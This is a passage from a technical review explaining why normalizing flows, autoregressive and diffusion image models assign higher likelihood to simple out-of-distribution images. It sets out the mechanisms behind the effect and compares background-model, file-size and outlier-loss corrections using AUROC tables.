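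They also used PNG file size alone as a detector, treating images with smaller files as more familiar. The table compares this detector with the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of file size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 48.3% |
| CelebA | 62.4% | 41.4% |
| Traffic signs | 59.9% | 35.7% |
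| Random noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |

File size reproduces the reversal on MNIST and SVHN almost exactly. It does not reproduce the results for faces and traffic signs, which tend to compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 images but get slightly lower likelihoods. PixelCNN++ must therefore use some information that PNG compression does not. That information could be a regularity of colour or texture that PNG compresses poorly, rather than anything semantic. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that Serrà and colleagues took their ID images from the training set, which makes the figures hard to compare with those in other papers. This probably has little effect on this table, because PixelCNN++ gave CIFAR-10 training and test images almost the same scores.

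In greyscale images, the empty background has a similar influence. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST and measured an AUROC of 9.1% for detecting MNIST images by their likelihood. The share of black pixels in an image correlated with its log-likelihood at 0.85. When they mapped each pixel's contribution to the log-likelihood, background pixels dominated the total in both datasets.

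Suppose a model gives each background pixel a probability of 0.99, which contributes 0.014 bits to the negative log-likelihood, and every other pixel a probability of 0.02, which contributes 5.6 bits. An image of a digit that is 80% background then averages 1.1 bits per dimension, and an image of a shirt that is 50% background averages 2.8. Even if the model gave the digit's non-background pixels half the probability, 0.01, the digit would average only 1.3 bits and still score as far more likely than the shirt.

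*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) found that a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST made larger prediction errors on MNIST than on clothing, but assigned MNIST the higher likelihood because its predictions there were more confident. The paper attributes this confidence to black background pixels, which a model can predict from a few neighbouring pixels.

The problem also occurs with DNA sequences. Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network on DNA from known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The likelihood it assigned to a sequence depended heavily on the share of G and C, and the AUROC for detecting the new classes was only 62.6%.

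### Newer image models

Better density models still assign higher probability to simple images. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained an energy-based model on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. It reached 3.36 bits per dimension, compared with 3.81 for Glow, although such comparisons are rough because researchers prepare the images differently. The model gave densely textured images the lowest probabilities and sparse images the highest. Overall brightness made little difference, but a wider range of brightness within an image lowered its probability.

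Guth and colleagues also trained two networks on non-overlapping halves of a dataset, and the networks gave nearly identical log-probabilities. The preference for sparse images therefore doesn't come from the particular photographs a model trained on. But the networks had the same architecture, so their agreement doesn't prove that either had learned the true density.

*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (Rao and Moyer, 2026) found the same bias in rectified flow, a continuous flow that learns nearly straight paths from noise to images. Among CIFAR-10 images held out from training, the model assigned higher likelihoods to simpler ones. Because all these images come from one dataset, differences between datasets can't explain the result.

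Their main experiment shows how strong the effect can be within a dataset. It used a related score, the network's error in reconstructing an image, to tell CIFAR-10 training images from held-out ones. Dividing this error by the image's JPEG file size raised the AUROC from 75.1% to 84.9%, because variation in image complexity had been hiding much of the difference between the two groups.

The evidence from larger images is less detailed. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, using its denoising loss as the score. They report that it failed badly on a dataset of textures but did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The model works on a compressed version of each image, not on raw pixels, and this did not prevent the failure on textures.

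*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranked ImageNet photographs within each class by a score that combines densities computed with and without the class label. In its hammerhead shark examples, the top images at low values of a parameter ω had simple compositions, while those at high values included more complex scenes. These examples don't establish whether the pattern holds across classes.

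### Changing the images

A correlation between smoothness and likelihood can't show that smoothness causes a high likelihood, because smooth images may also differ in content. For example, images of house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals, but they also show digits rather than animals. The choice of datasets can also inflate a correlation, as when Serrà and colleagues included both blank images and random noise. Stronger evidence comes from changing an image and measuring its likelihood again.

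Serrà and colleagues divided random-noise images into square blocks, from single pixels up to the whole 32 × 32 image, and filled each block with its average. The likelihood under Glow rose steadily as the blocks grew. None of these images shows an object, so content can't explain the increase. But averaging also reduces contrast. The original noise has a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels, and averaging over the whole image cuts this to about 2, leaving an almost uniform mid-grey, so the experiment can't separate the effect of larger blocks from that of lower contrast.

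In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred photographs of faces and found that this always increased their likelihood under a diffusion model, with stronger blur producing a larger increase. They also report a 97% correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in an image, measured by PNG file size. Six-sevenths of the images in that comparison were blurred copies, so the correlation overstates how well file size predicts the likelihood of ordinary photographs.

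When Karczewski and colleagues steered the generation process towards high density, it produced blurry images and cartoon-like drawings. These had higher likelihoods than ordinary generated samples, although the training data contained no cartoons.

Blurring removes recognisable detail as well as roughness. Schirrmeister and colleagues separated the two with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes determine how strongly pixels a given distance apart are correlated, averaged over the image. The phases determine where the waves line up to form edges, so they carry most of the recognisable content.

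One experiment combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and converted the result back into pixels. The mixed image looked much more like the one that supplied the phases. But under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its likelihood had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the phases. Glow's likelihood therefore tracked the pixel correlations, which the amplitudes determine, rather than the visible content. Mixed images are unusual, so this doesn't prove that phase never affects the likelihood of a natural photograph.

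The likelihood can contain information specific to the training data even when the rank correlation is near-perfect. Nalisnick and colleagues' results showed that training on images of house numbers raises their likelihood. This gain barely changes the ranking because likelihoods vary much more from image to image, but scores that subtract file size or the likelihood of a background model can use it.

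### Splitting the likelihood by scale

Glow also allows a split inside the network. The version that Schirrmeister and colleagues used processes an image at three scales, on grids of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 positions. After the first scale, half of the numbers leave the network as z₁ and the other half, h₁, continue. After the second, half of those leave as z₂ and the rest, h₂, continue. The last scale turns h₂ into z₃. With h₀ = x, y₁ = (h₁, z₁), y₂ = (h₂, z₂) and y₃ = z₃, the log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions:

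log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

cᵢ(x) = log p_Z(zᵢ) + log |det ∂yᵢ/∂hᵢ₋₁|

By the change-of-variables formula, c₃ is the log-density of h₂. Using c₃ alone therefore means discarding three-quarters of the 3,072 numbers and applying the density rule to the 768 that remain. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were these:

| Score | SVHN | LSUN (rooms and outdoor scenes) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
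| Full likelihood | 8.8% | 69.3% | 51.7% |
| 16 × 16 scale, c₁ | 7.0% | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| 8 × 8 scale, c₂ | 13.5% | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| 4 × 4 scale, c₃ | 92.9% | 82.8% | 60.0% |

The first two scales dominate the total because their contributions vary much more from image to image than the last scale's. These contributions also rank images almost identically whether the model was trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The last scale's contribution (c₃) depends far more on the training data. Across models trained on different datasets, the average correlation was 0.26 for c₃ and 0.99 for the full likelihood.

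Schirrmeister and colleagues also swapped z₃ between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image, then ran the network backwards to recover pixels. The recognisable content moved with z₃. When they held z₃ fixed and adjusted z₁ and z₂ to maximise the likelihood, fine detail blurred and only the overall shape remained.

The last scale may be responding to an image's overall layout and not to the class of object in it. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in layout, which a 4 × 4 grid can still represent, and this could explain the SVHN result. CIFAR-100 contains different classes but similar photographs, and its AUROC rose only from 51.7% to 60.0%. Removing most of the influence of local statistics corrects the reversed ranking, but it doesn't make the score sensitive to classes.

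### Changing the network

To test whether architecture matters, Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, with fully connected layers, which can combine values from anywhere in it. They trained both versions on FashionMNIST and used MNIST as the out-of-distribution data.

| Glow trained on FashionMNIST | Bits per dimension | AUROC against MNIST |
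|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.9 | 15% |
| Fully connected | 4.8 | 81% |

The fully connected version was a much better detector than the convolutional one, even though it was a much worse density model. Its likelihood for clothing fell by 1.9 bits per dimension, and its likelihood for digits must have fallen further, because the ranking reversed. Fully connected models trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST also no longer shared a ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.2, compared with 0.85 for the convolutional models.

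Besides using a different type of layer, the fully connected version had 8 processing steps per scale instead of 32, and some of its layers kept their random starting weights throughout training, so its success may come partly from fitting the data badly. But both versions were trained on the same images to maximise likelihood, so the two datasets alone can't explain the reversed ranking.

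## What the layers of a normalizing flow learn, and whether other architectures differ

The fully connected version of Glow shows that a network's design affects which images get high likelihood. The standard RealNVP and Glow do most of their modelling in coupling layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these layers learn to predict some pixels from others, in ways that work about as well on unfamiliar images as on the training data.

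### One coupling layer, step by step

An affine coupling layer transforms an image as follows:

1. A mask divides the pixel values into a visible part v and a hidden part h. A checkerboard mask, for example, hides every other pixel.
2. A neural network takes v as input and outputs two numbers for each hidden value, a shift t and a scale s.
3. The layer leaves v unchanged and replaces h with (h + t(v)) · exp(s(v)).

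The next layer usually swaps the visible and hidden parts, so every pixel changes at some point. The layer is easy to invert, however complicated the network is, because v is unchanged. One can recompute t and s from v, then divide by exp(s) and subtract t.

The determinant is also easy to compute. The layer stretches each hidden value by its own factor exp(s) and doesn't stretch the visible values, so the log-determinant is the sum of the scales:

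log |det| = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + ...

Maximum-likelihood training therefore favours large scales. But a large scale pushes the outputs away from zero, towards values where the Gaussian density is low. The layer can use a large scale without this penalty only if h + t is close to zero, which means −t must predict h well. So an image gets a high likelihood when the coupling layers can predict its hidden pixels accurately.

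In this example, a layer predicts that a hidden pixel has the same brightness as its visible neighbour, once in a smooth patch and once in a textured patch. We assume the network can also estimate each patch's roughness from other visible pixels and set s so that an error of typical size for that patch becomes 1.

| | Smooth patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Visible pixel | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden pixel | 102 | 120 |
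| Prediction error, h + t | 2 | 20 |
| Scale, s | −log 2 = −0.69 | −log 20 = −3.00 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian log-density of the output | −1.42 | −1.42 |
| Contribution to log p(x) | −2.11 | −4.41 |

The hidden pixel in the smooth patch gets ten times the density of the one in the textured patch. The two outputs are the same, so the whole difference comes from the scale. The network can't use the larger scale everywhere, because with s = −0.69 the textured pixel's output would be 10 and its contribution would fall to −51.6.

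This calculation does not depend on what the patches show. If every pixel value behaved like this, halving all the prediction errors would add one bit per dimension to the log-likelihood, which is about the gap Nalisnick and colleagues measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

The determinant also dominates in a trained flow. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow. This ranking correlated at 0.9975 with the ranking by log-determinant, but at only 0.59 with the ranking by the Gaussian term. They suggest that the Gaussian term varies little because most latent vectors lie at nearly the same distance from the origin.

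Prediction error also explains why very faint noise can remove SVHN's likelihood advantage over CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues had attributed that advantage to SVHN's smaller pixel variance. To test this, Lu and colleagues added noise that raised SVHN's variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet the noisy SVHN images had lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so variance can't be the explanation.

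Noise this faint has a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels. In the example above, it would raise the typical error in the smooth patch from 2 to about 3, which would lower the log-likelihood by 0.4 nats per hidden pixel. In the textured patch, the log-likelihood would fall by less than 0.01 nats.

### Two ways to predict a hidden pixel

With a checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on FashionMNIST and gave it MNIST digits. Its networks predicted the hidden pixels of the digits easily, although the training data contained only clothing. The scales were largest in the background and in large areas of one colour, where a hidden pixel almost certainly matches its neighbours. The same happened with colour images, where −t in the first layers of a RealNVP trained on ImageNet closely matched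 a CelebA face.

RealNVP and Glow also use channel-wise masks, which hide some of the channels. Before applying one, the flow splits each 2 × 2 block of pixels into separate channels. The neighbours of a hidden pixel are in the visible channels, so the network can still use them.

To test prediction without visible neighbours, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST with horizontal masks, which hide the bottom half of the image in one layer and the top half in the next. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. But the second layer predicted the top half almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits.

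A network trained on clothing can't work out the top half of a digit from the bottom half alone. The second layer could do it because the first layer had slightly altered the bottom half so that it carried information about the top. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

To see how co-adaptation can raise the likelihood, suppose two neighbouring pixels in the top half have brightness 100 and 102, and a background pixel in the bottom half has brightness 0.

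1. The first layer changes the bottom half. It adds the value of the first top pixel to the background pixel, which becomes 100.
2. The second layer changes the top half. Its mask hides both top pixels, so it can't use one to predict the other directly. But it can use the 100 in the bottom half to predict the 102, with an error of only 2.
3. The third layer changes the bottom half again. The first top pixel is still 100, so the layer subtracts 100 from the background pixel and restores it to 0.

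Adding and subtracting leave the determinant unchanged, so these extra steps do not lower the likelihood. The flow has used the similarity of two neighbouring pixels even though its masks always hide them together. This works for any image with similar neighbouring pixels and a predictable background, whether it shows a shirt or a digit.

Kirichenko and colleagues note that large areas of one colour help with both mechanisms, which would explain why simple images and empty backgrounds get high likelihoods. They observed co-adaptation directly only with horizontal masks, and suppose that it also occurs with the standard masks.

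### What the latent vector preserves

A flow's latent vector has one number for each pixel value in the image, so one can display it as an image. Kirichenko and colleagues did this for a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST. The latent images looked mostly like noise, but the edges of an MNIST digit were still recognisable.

Flows add random noise to each pixel value to make it continuous, so the same picture gives a slightly different latent image each time. Averaging 40 of these latent images made the edges clear. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the flow represents an image's appearance rather than its content.

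Another of their experiments suggests that the flow does learn something about content. Using a RealNVP trained on CelebA, they replaced the latent values for a 10 × 10 square in the centre of an image with random ones. When they converted the result back into pixels, the square contained a face and the rest of the image was almost unchanged. This happened with images from SVHN and CIFAR-10 as well as CelebA.

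The flow had therefore learned what faces look like, and this knowledge affected the images it generated. The knowledge can still have little effect on the likelihood, which adds up thousands of pixel predictions, most of which don't require any information about faces.

### Making prediction harder

If these two mechanisms cause the reversed ranking, blocking them should improve the ranking. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in RealNVP models of the same size, each with eight coupling layers. The third, the cycle mask, divides the image into four quadrants, and each layer updates one quadrant using only the previous quadrant. Information about a quadrant must pass through the others before the flow can use it to predict that same quadrant, which makes co-adaptation harder.

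| Mask | Trained on FashionMNIST | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | MNIST scores higher | SVHN scores higher |
| Horizontal | MNIST scores higher, but less clearly | SVHN scores higher, but less clearly |
| Cycle | FashionMNIST scores higher on average | SVHN scores slightly higher |

They also restricted the network that computes t and s by inserting a bottleneck in the middle of it. The bottleneck is a pair of fully connected layers that compress the data to l numbers and expand them again. If l is small, the network can't copy its input to its output, so it can't predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours.

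With l = 100, a flow trained on FashionMNIST already gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits, although the two sets of likelihoods overlapped. They overlapped less at l = 50 and l = 10. With l = 10, the network predicted the hidden pixels of digits badly, and its middle-layer predictions for digits looked like clothing.

As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than the result from the fully connected Glow, because that model also fitted its training data much worse.

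Neither change corrected the ranking of CelebA and SVHN. Narrowing the bottleneck from 150 numbers to 80 and then 30 improved the ranking, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than CelebA. One possible reason is that images of house numbers are so smooth that even a narrow bottleneck can carry enough information to predict most of each image. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the changes reduce the problem but don't solve it.

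### Training a flow to reject a dataset

RealNVP can separate pairs of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN if training tells it which one to reject. To do this, Kirichenko and colleagues maximised the following objective, which they call negative training:

(average log p(x) over the training data) − (average log p(x) over unfamiliar images with log p(x) > c)

The second average leaves out images whose log-likelihood is already below c. Without this limit, training could increase the objective forever by pushing the log-likelihood of these images towards minus infinity. For colour images, c is −100,000, far below the average log-likelihood of about −7,400 nats for CIFAR-10 images under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model.

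The flow learned to reject only the dataset it trained against. After training to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, it gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and it did the same for CelebA after training to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

A more varied set of negative examples may work better. Kirichenko and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues trained a PixelCNN to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 then scored higher than every other benchmark dataset. However, this approach needs a broad sample of unfamiliar images, and Tiny Images covers a huge range of subjects.

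### Flows without coupling layers

The reversed ranking depends on training on pixels as well as on the coupling layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on two tables of particle-physics measurements, using one class of event as ID data and the other as OOD data. The AUROCs were between 71% and 88%, so the ranking wasn't reversed. The same type of flow also detected unfamiliar images better when trained on embeddings from an image classifier than on pixels.

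The failure doesn't require coupling layers either. Residual flows have no masks, and each layer adds a correction g(x) to its whole input x. A limit on how quickly g can change keeps the layer invertible. Kim and Yoon tested both residual flows and Glow, and the table compares their AUROCs with those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

| ID data | OOD data | RealNVP (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Glow (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Glow (Kim and Yoon) | Residual flow (Kim and Yoon) |
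|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8% | 13.3% | 73.6% | 88.0% |

The residual flow is even worse than the others at detecting SVHN. It doesn't mask any pixels, so co-adaptation between masked parts can't be the only cause of the failure. The continuous flow of Bomatter and colleagues has no coupling layers either, and it also ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10.

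The result for FashionMNIST is less consistent. Glow fails badly in one study and does fairly well in the other, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the result. Kim and Yoon enlarged the grey images to 32 × 32 pixels, copied them into three colour channels, and used a smaller Glow for these datasets than for the colour ones. Any of these choices could have changed the ranking.

### Autoregressive models and transformers

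The strongest flows now use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) describes transformer autoregressive flows, or TARFlows, as the state of the art among flows in image quality and scalability. A TARFlow divides an image into a sequence and updates each element z_j using the elements before it:

new z_j = (z_j − μ(earlier elements)) · exp(−α(earlier elements))

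This is the same step as in a coupling layer, with −μ as the shift and −α as the scale. A transformer computes μ and α, and successive layers usually process the sequence in opposite directions. *STARFlow* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in which the log-determinant is also a sum over the scales. A TARFlow therefore also gives an image a high likelihood if it can predict each element accurately. Its transformer can use distant parts of the image, but nearby parts are often the most useful for prediction.

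Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a TARFlow's likelihood detects OOD images. The closest evidence comes from iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel but isn't a flow. Lu and colleagues compared it with PixelCNN++ and Glow. They trained each model in several ways and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood each time. The table gives the correlation between each ranking and the ranking from the same model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Where a cell has two figures, they come from different points in training.

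| Training data | Glow | PixelCNN++ | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.94 |
| The single image with the lowest likelihood | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.96, 0.94 |

Glow favours simple images to some extent even before training, so part of its preference comes from the architecture. PixelCNN++ and iGPT acquire the preference during training, but they don't need simple training images to do so, because the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood are the most complex ones.

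Most surprisingly, iGPT trained on one cluttered photograph ranked the test images almost exactly as it did after training on all 50,000 images. PixelCNN++ instead ranked them by how closely their colours and textures resembled those of the one training image. Lu and colleagues suspect that its convolutions overfitted to local appearance.

A transformer can use distant pixels, but it still tends to assign higher density to simple images. With normal training, iGPT's ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first, compared with 0.90 for PixelCNN++. Lu and colleagues don't claim to explain why such different networks produce similar rankings.

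### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have neither masks nor a fixed pixel order, but their likelihoods show the same problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the pixels of CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods with its continuous-flow formula. Their histogram shows that SVHN images tended to get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this to the pixel representation rather than likelihood itself.

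Lu and colleagues also tested the ImageNet model of Guth and colleagues, which they class as a diffusion model. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 test images had a correlation of 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++, even though the two models had different architectures and training data.

Li and colleagues used a diffusion transformer trained only on ImageNet to remove noise they had added to texture images. It often restored the images accurately. This can make out-of-distribution detection fail, because an image with a low denoising error counts as familiar. Similarly, a coupling layer trained on clothing can fill in the hidden pixels of a digit.

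*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) offers a likely reason. It compared the denoising networks in image diffusion models with the optimal denoiser for their training data. All the networks departed from the optimum in similar ways, which the paper attributes to a bias towards local operations. A simple procedure that denoised small patches and combined them reproduced much of the networks' behaviour. A denoiser that works this way should be able to restore any image made of ordinary patches, even if the whole image is unlike anything in the training data.

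The choice of score matters as well as the model. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) lists an AUROC of 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for a detector based on a pixel-space diffusion model. This detector hides parts of the image in a checkerboard pattern, has the model fill them in, and compares the result with the original using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on the features of a pretrained network. Those features may account for some of the detector's success.

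## Correcting the likelihood without class labels

If the reversed ranking comes from low-level statistics that most images share, removing their contribution from the score should restore detection. Researchers have tried several ways to do this without class labels. A correction that removes only the shared part should improve detection of SVHN, not worsen it where the likelihood already works, and leave a score that depends on what distinguishes the training data.

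### A background model trained on noisy images

Ren and colleagues assume that an image has a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and that the two are independent, so p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). They train one model p on the ordinary images and a second model p₀, with the same architecture, on copies in which random values replace about 10 to 20% of the pixels. The noise damages shapes but leaves general statistics, such as the amount of background, mostly intact. The score is

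log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and a low value marks an image as unfamiliar. If both models predict the background equally well, its terms cancel and only log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S) remains.

In the earlier example of a shirt and a digit, the model gave each background pixel a probability of 0.99, and each other pixel 0.02 in the shirt and 0.01 in the digit. Suppose the background model gives 0.99 to background pixels and 0.01 to all others. The shirt, which is half background, then scores 0.5 bits per pixel and the digit scores 0, so the empty background no longer raises the digit's score.

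PixelCNN++ behaved much like this. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC from 9.1% to 99.6%. Digits scored close to 0, and clothing scored mostly above 0. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. For DNA from newly discovered bacteria, it rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, and the score became roughly independent of the share of G and C bases.

A drawback of the method is that the right amount of noise varies and has to be tuned on OOD data. Ren and colleagues used a second OOD dataset for this, such as grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They suggest using simulated OOD data when no real examples are available.

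### Subtracting the file size

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor in place of the background model. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high value marks an image as unfamiliar. Because file size corresponds to a negative log-likelihood, S is also a likelihood ratio. It requires no second model and no tuning.

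With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, and against traffic signs from 60.9% to 93.1%. Against CIFAR-100, it rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, but that figure is too high because Serrà and colleagues took their ID images from the training set. The score even separated CIFAR-10's own test images from those training images with an AUROC of 61.8%. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC was only 53.5% for CIFAR-100 and 51.4% for the CIFAR-10 test images.

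How well the correction works also depends on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. All three are lossless, but they exploit different regularities, and the correction removes only the regularities that the compressor captures.

### When the likelihood already works

Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that neither of these papers tested dataset pairs on which the plain likelihood succeeds. Kim and Yoon later tested such pairs with Glow, using PNG for the file sizes and a fixed 20% noise rate for the background model.

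| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Minus file size | Ratio to noisy-image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.1% | 87.2% | 84.8% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 12.9% | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 73.6% | 86.0% | 96.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 52.7% | 10.8% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 61.6% | 15.5% |

Both corrections help in the first three rows, but in the last two they ruin a detector that was nearly perfect without them. The damage depends on the model, since with a residual flow the ratio still reached 96.4% on SVHN against CIFAR-10. A user who doesn't know what the OOD data will look like can't tell in advance whether either correction will help.

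Schirrmeister and colleagues saw the same problem with PNG. Using it for the correction lowered the AUROC of their SVHN-trained Glow against CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 74.4%. They explain that Glow and PNG capture the common properties of images differently, so subtracting one score from the other leaves a remainder unrelated to how familiar the image is.

This can hide a real difference. Suppose a Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.1 bits per dimension for a house number and 4.0 for a photograph, while PNG needs 3.6 and 5.9. Glow needs 1.9 more for the photograph, partly because the photograph is rougher and partly because it is unfamiliar. PNG needs 2.3 more only because it compresses rough images poorly. S is −1.5 for the house number and −1.9 for the photograph, so the photograph looks more familiar.

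Results on faces conflict. The table shows a large improvement for CelebA against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues instead found that subtracting PNG size from the likelihood of a continuous flow trained on CelebA lowered the AUROC from 17.9% to 7.7% against SVHN, and from 72.8% to 22.4% against CIFAR-10. The two studies used different flows, but it is unclear why that would make such a large difference.

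### The same architecture trained on general images

A better background model would capture the common properties of images in the same way as the model it corrects. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore train two copies of one architecture, p_in on the ID data and p_g on Tiny Images, and use the score

log p_in(x) − log p_g(x)

The general model needs to be trained only once and can be reused for other ID datasets. To save time, training of p_in also starts from the general model's weights. The table gives AUROCs for Glow with different background models.

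| ID data | OOD data | None | PNG | Glow on Tiny Images | PixelCNN++ on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8% | 75.4% | 93.9% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.3% | 83.6% | 89.2% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 74.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The matched ratio corrects the ranking of SVHN without harming the reverse direction. PixelCNN++ fits images better than Glow does, yet it is a far worse background model for Glow when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. We can see why by splitting the mismatched score into two parts:

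log p_in,Glow − log p_g,PixelCNN = (log p_in,Glow − log p_g,Glow) + (log p_g,Glow − log p_g,PixelCNN)

The first bracket is the matched ratio. The second compares two architectures trained on the same general images, so it contains no information about the ID data. PixelCNN++ improves on Glow more for CIFAR photographs than for house numbers, which makes the second bracket more negative for the photographs. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10, this bias makes ID images more likely to be rejected. When SVHN is the ID data, it makes the OOD photographs more likely to be rejected, so the mismatched score still reaches 100%.

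The bias can also help. A PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and corrected by the general Glow reached 94.8% against SVHN, as good as the matched pair's 94.4%. The bias is of little use against CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, and there the model reached 57.5%, compared with 63.5% for the matched pair.

Another result supports the claim that the ratio works by removing shared statistics. These statistics matter least in the contribution of Glow's last scale, so the ratio should have less to remove there. Applying the ratio to that contribution alone lowered the AUROC from 92.9% to 83.6% against SVHN and from 82.8% to 75.1% against LSUN, but raised it from 60.0% to 66.1% against CIFAR-100.

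The best background model is one trained on data close to the ID data. In a test on brain scans, one type of MRI image was the ID data and three other types were OOD. The likelihood alone reached 53.3%, and the ratio to the Tiny Images model reached 68.3%. The ratio to a model trained on all four types reached 78.3%, but that model had seen the OOD types in training.

### General images as negative examples

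The ratio compares two finished models. Schirrmeister and colleagues also use the general images while training p_in, by adding an outlier loss for each general image x:

loss(x) = −λ · log σ( [log p_g(x) − log p_in(x)] / T )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, λ sets the weight of the loss, and T is a scaling constant. The loss treats the likelihood ratio as the output of a classifier that should identify x as a general image. If the two models give x the same likelihood, the loss is 0.69λ. When log p_g exceeds log p_in by 3T, the loss is only 0.05λ, so training does little to lower p_in further. The loss needs no class labels for either set of images.

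These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The margin loss is an earlier alternative from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training of p_in | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Likelihood | 8.8% | 51.7% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary | Ratio | 93.9% | 66.8% | 89.2% |
| Margin loss | Likelihood | 84.2% | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Outlier loss | Likelihood | 95.5% | 84.9% | 94.9% |
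| Outlier loss | Ratio | 98.6% | 84.5% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the outlier loss improves the plain likelihood by 33 points, more than twice the gain from the ratio, and taking the ratio after this training no longer helps. The ratio can only use what p_in learned from ordinary training, which was mostly how to predict pixels. The outlier loss rewards the model for learning whatever separates CIFAR-10 from other photographs, including the objects in them.

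Tiny Images is far more varied than the single datasets used in RealNVP's negative training. The images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also came from Tiny Images, so the negative examples cover much the same subjects as CIFAR-100. The 84.9% therefore measures how well the model detects roughly the kind of image it learned to reject.

The gain is much smaller in the other direction, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The ratio reached 59.8% after outlier training, and training the general model to reject ID images as well raised this only to 62.5%. This is probably because 100 varied classes are harder to distinguish from general photographs than 10 are.

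### Typicality, regret and local dimension

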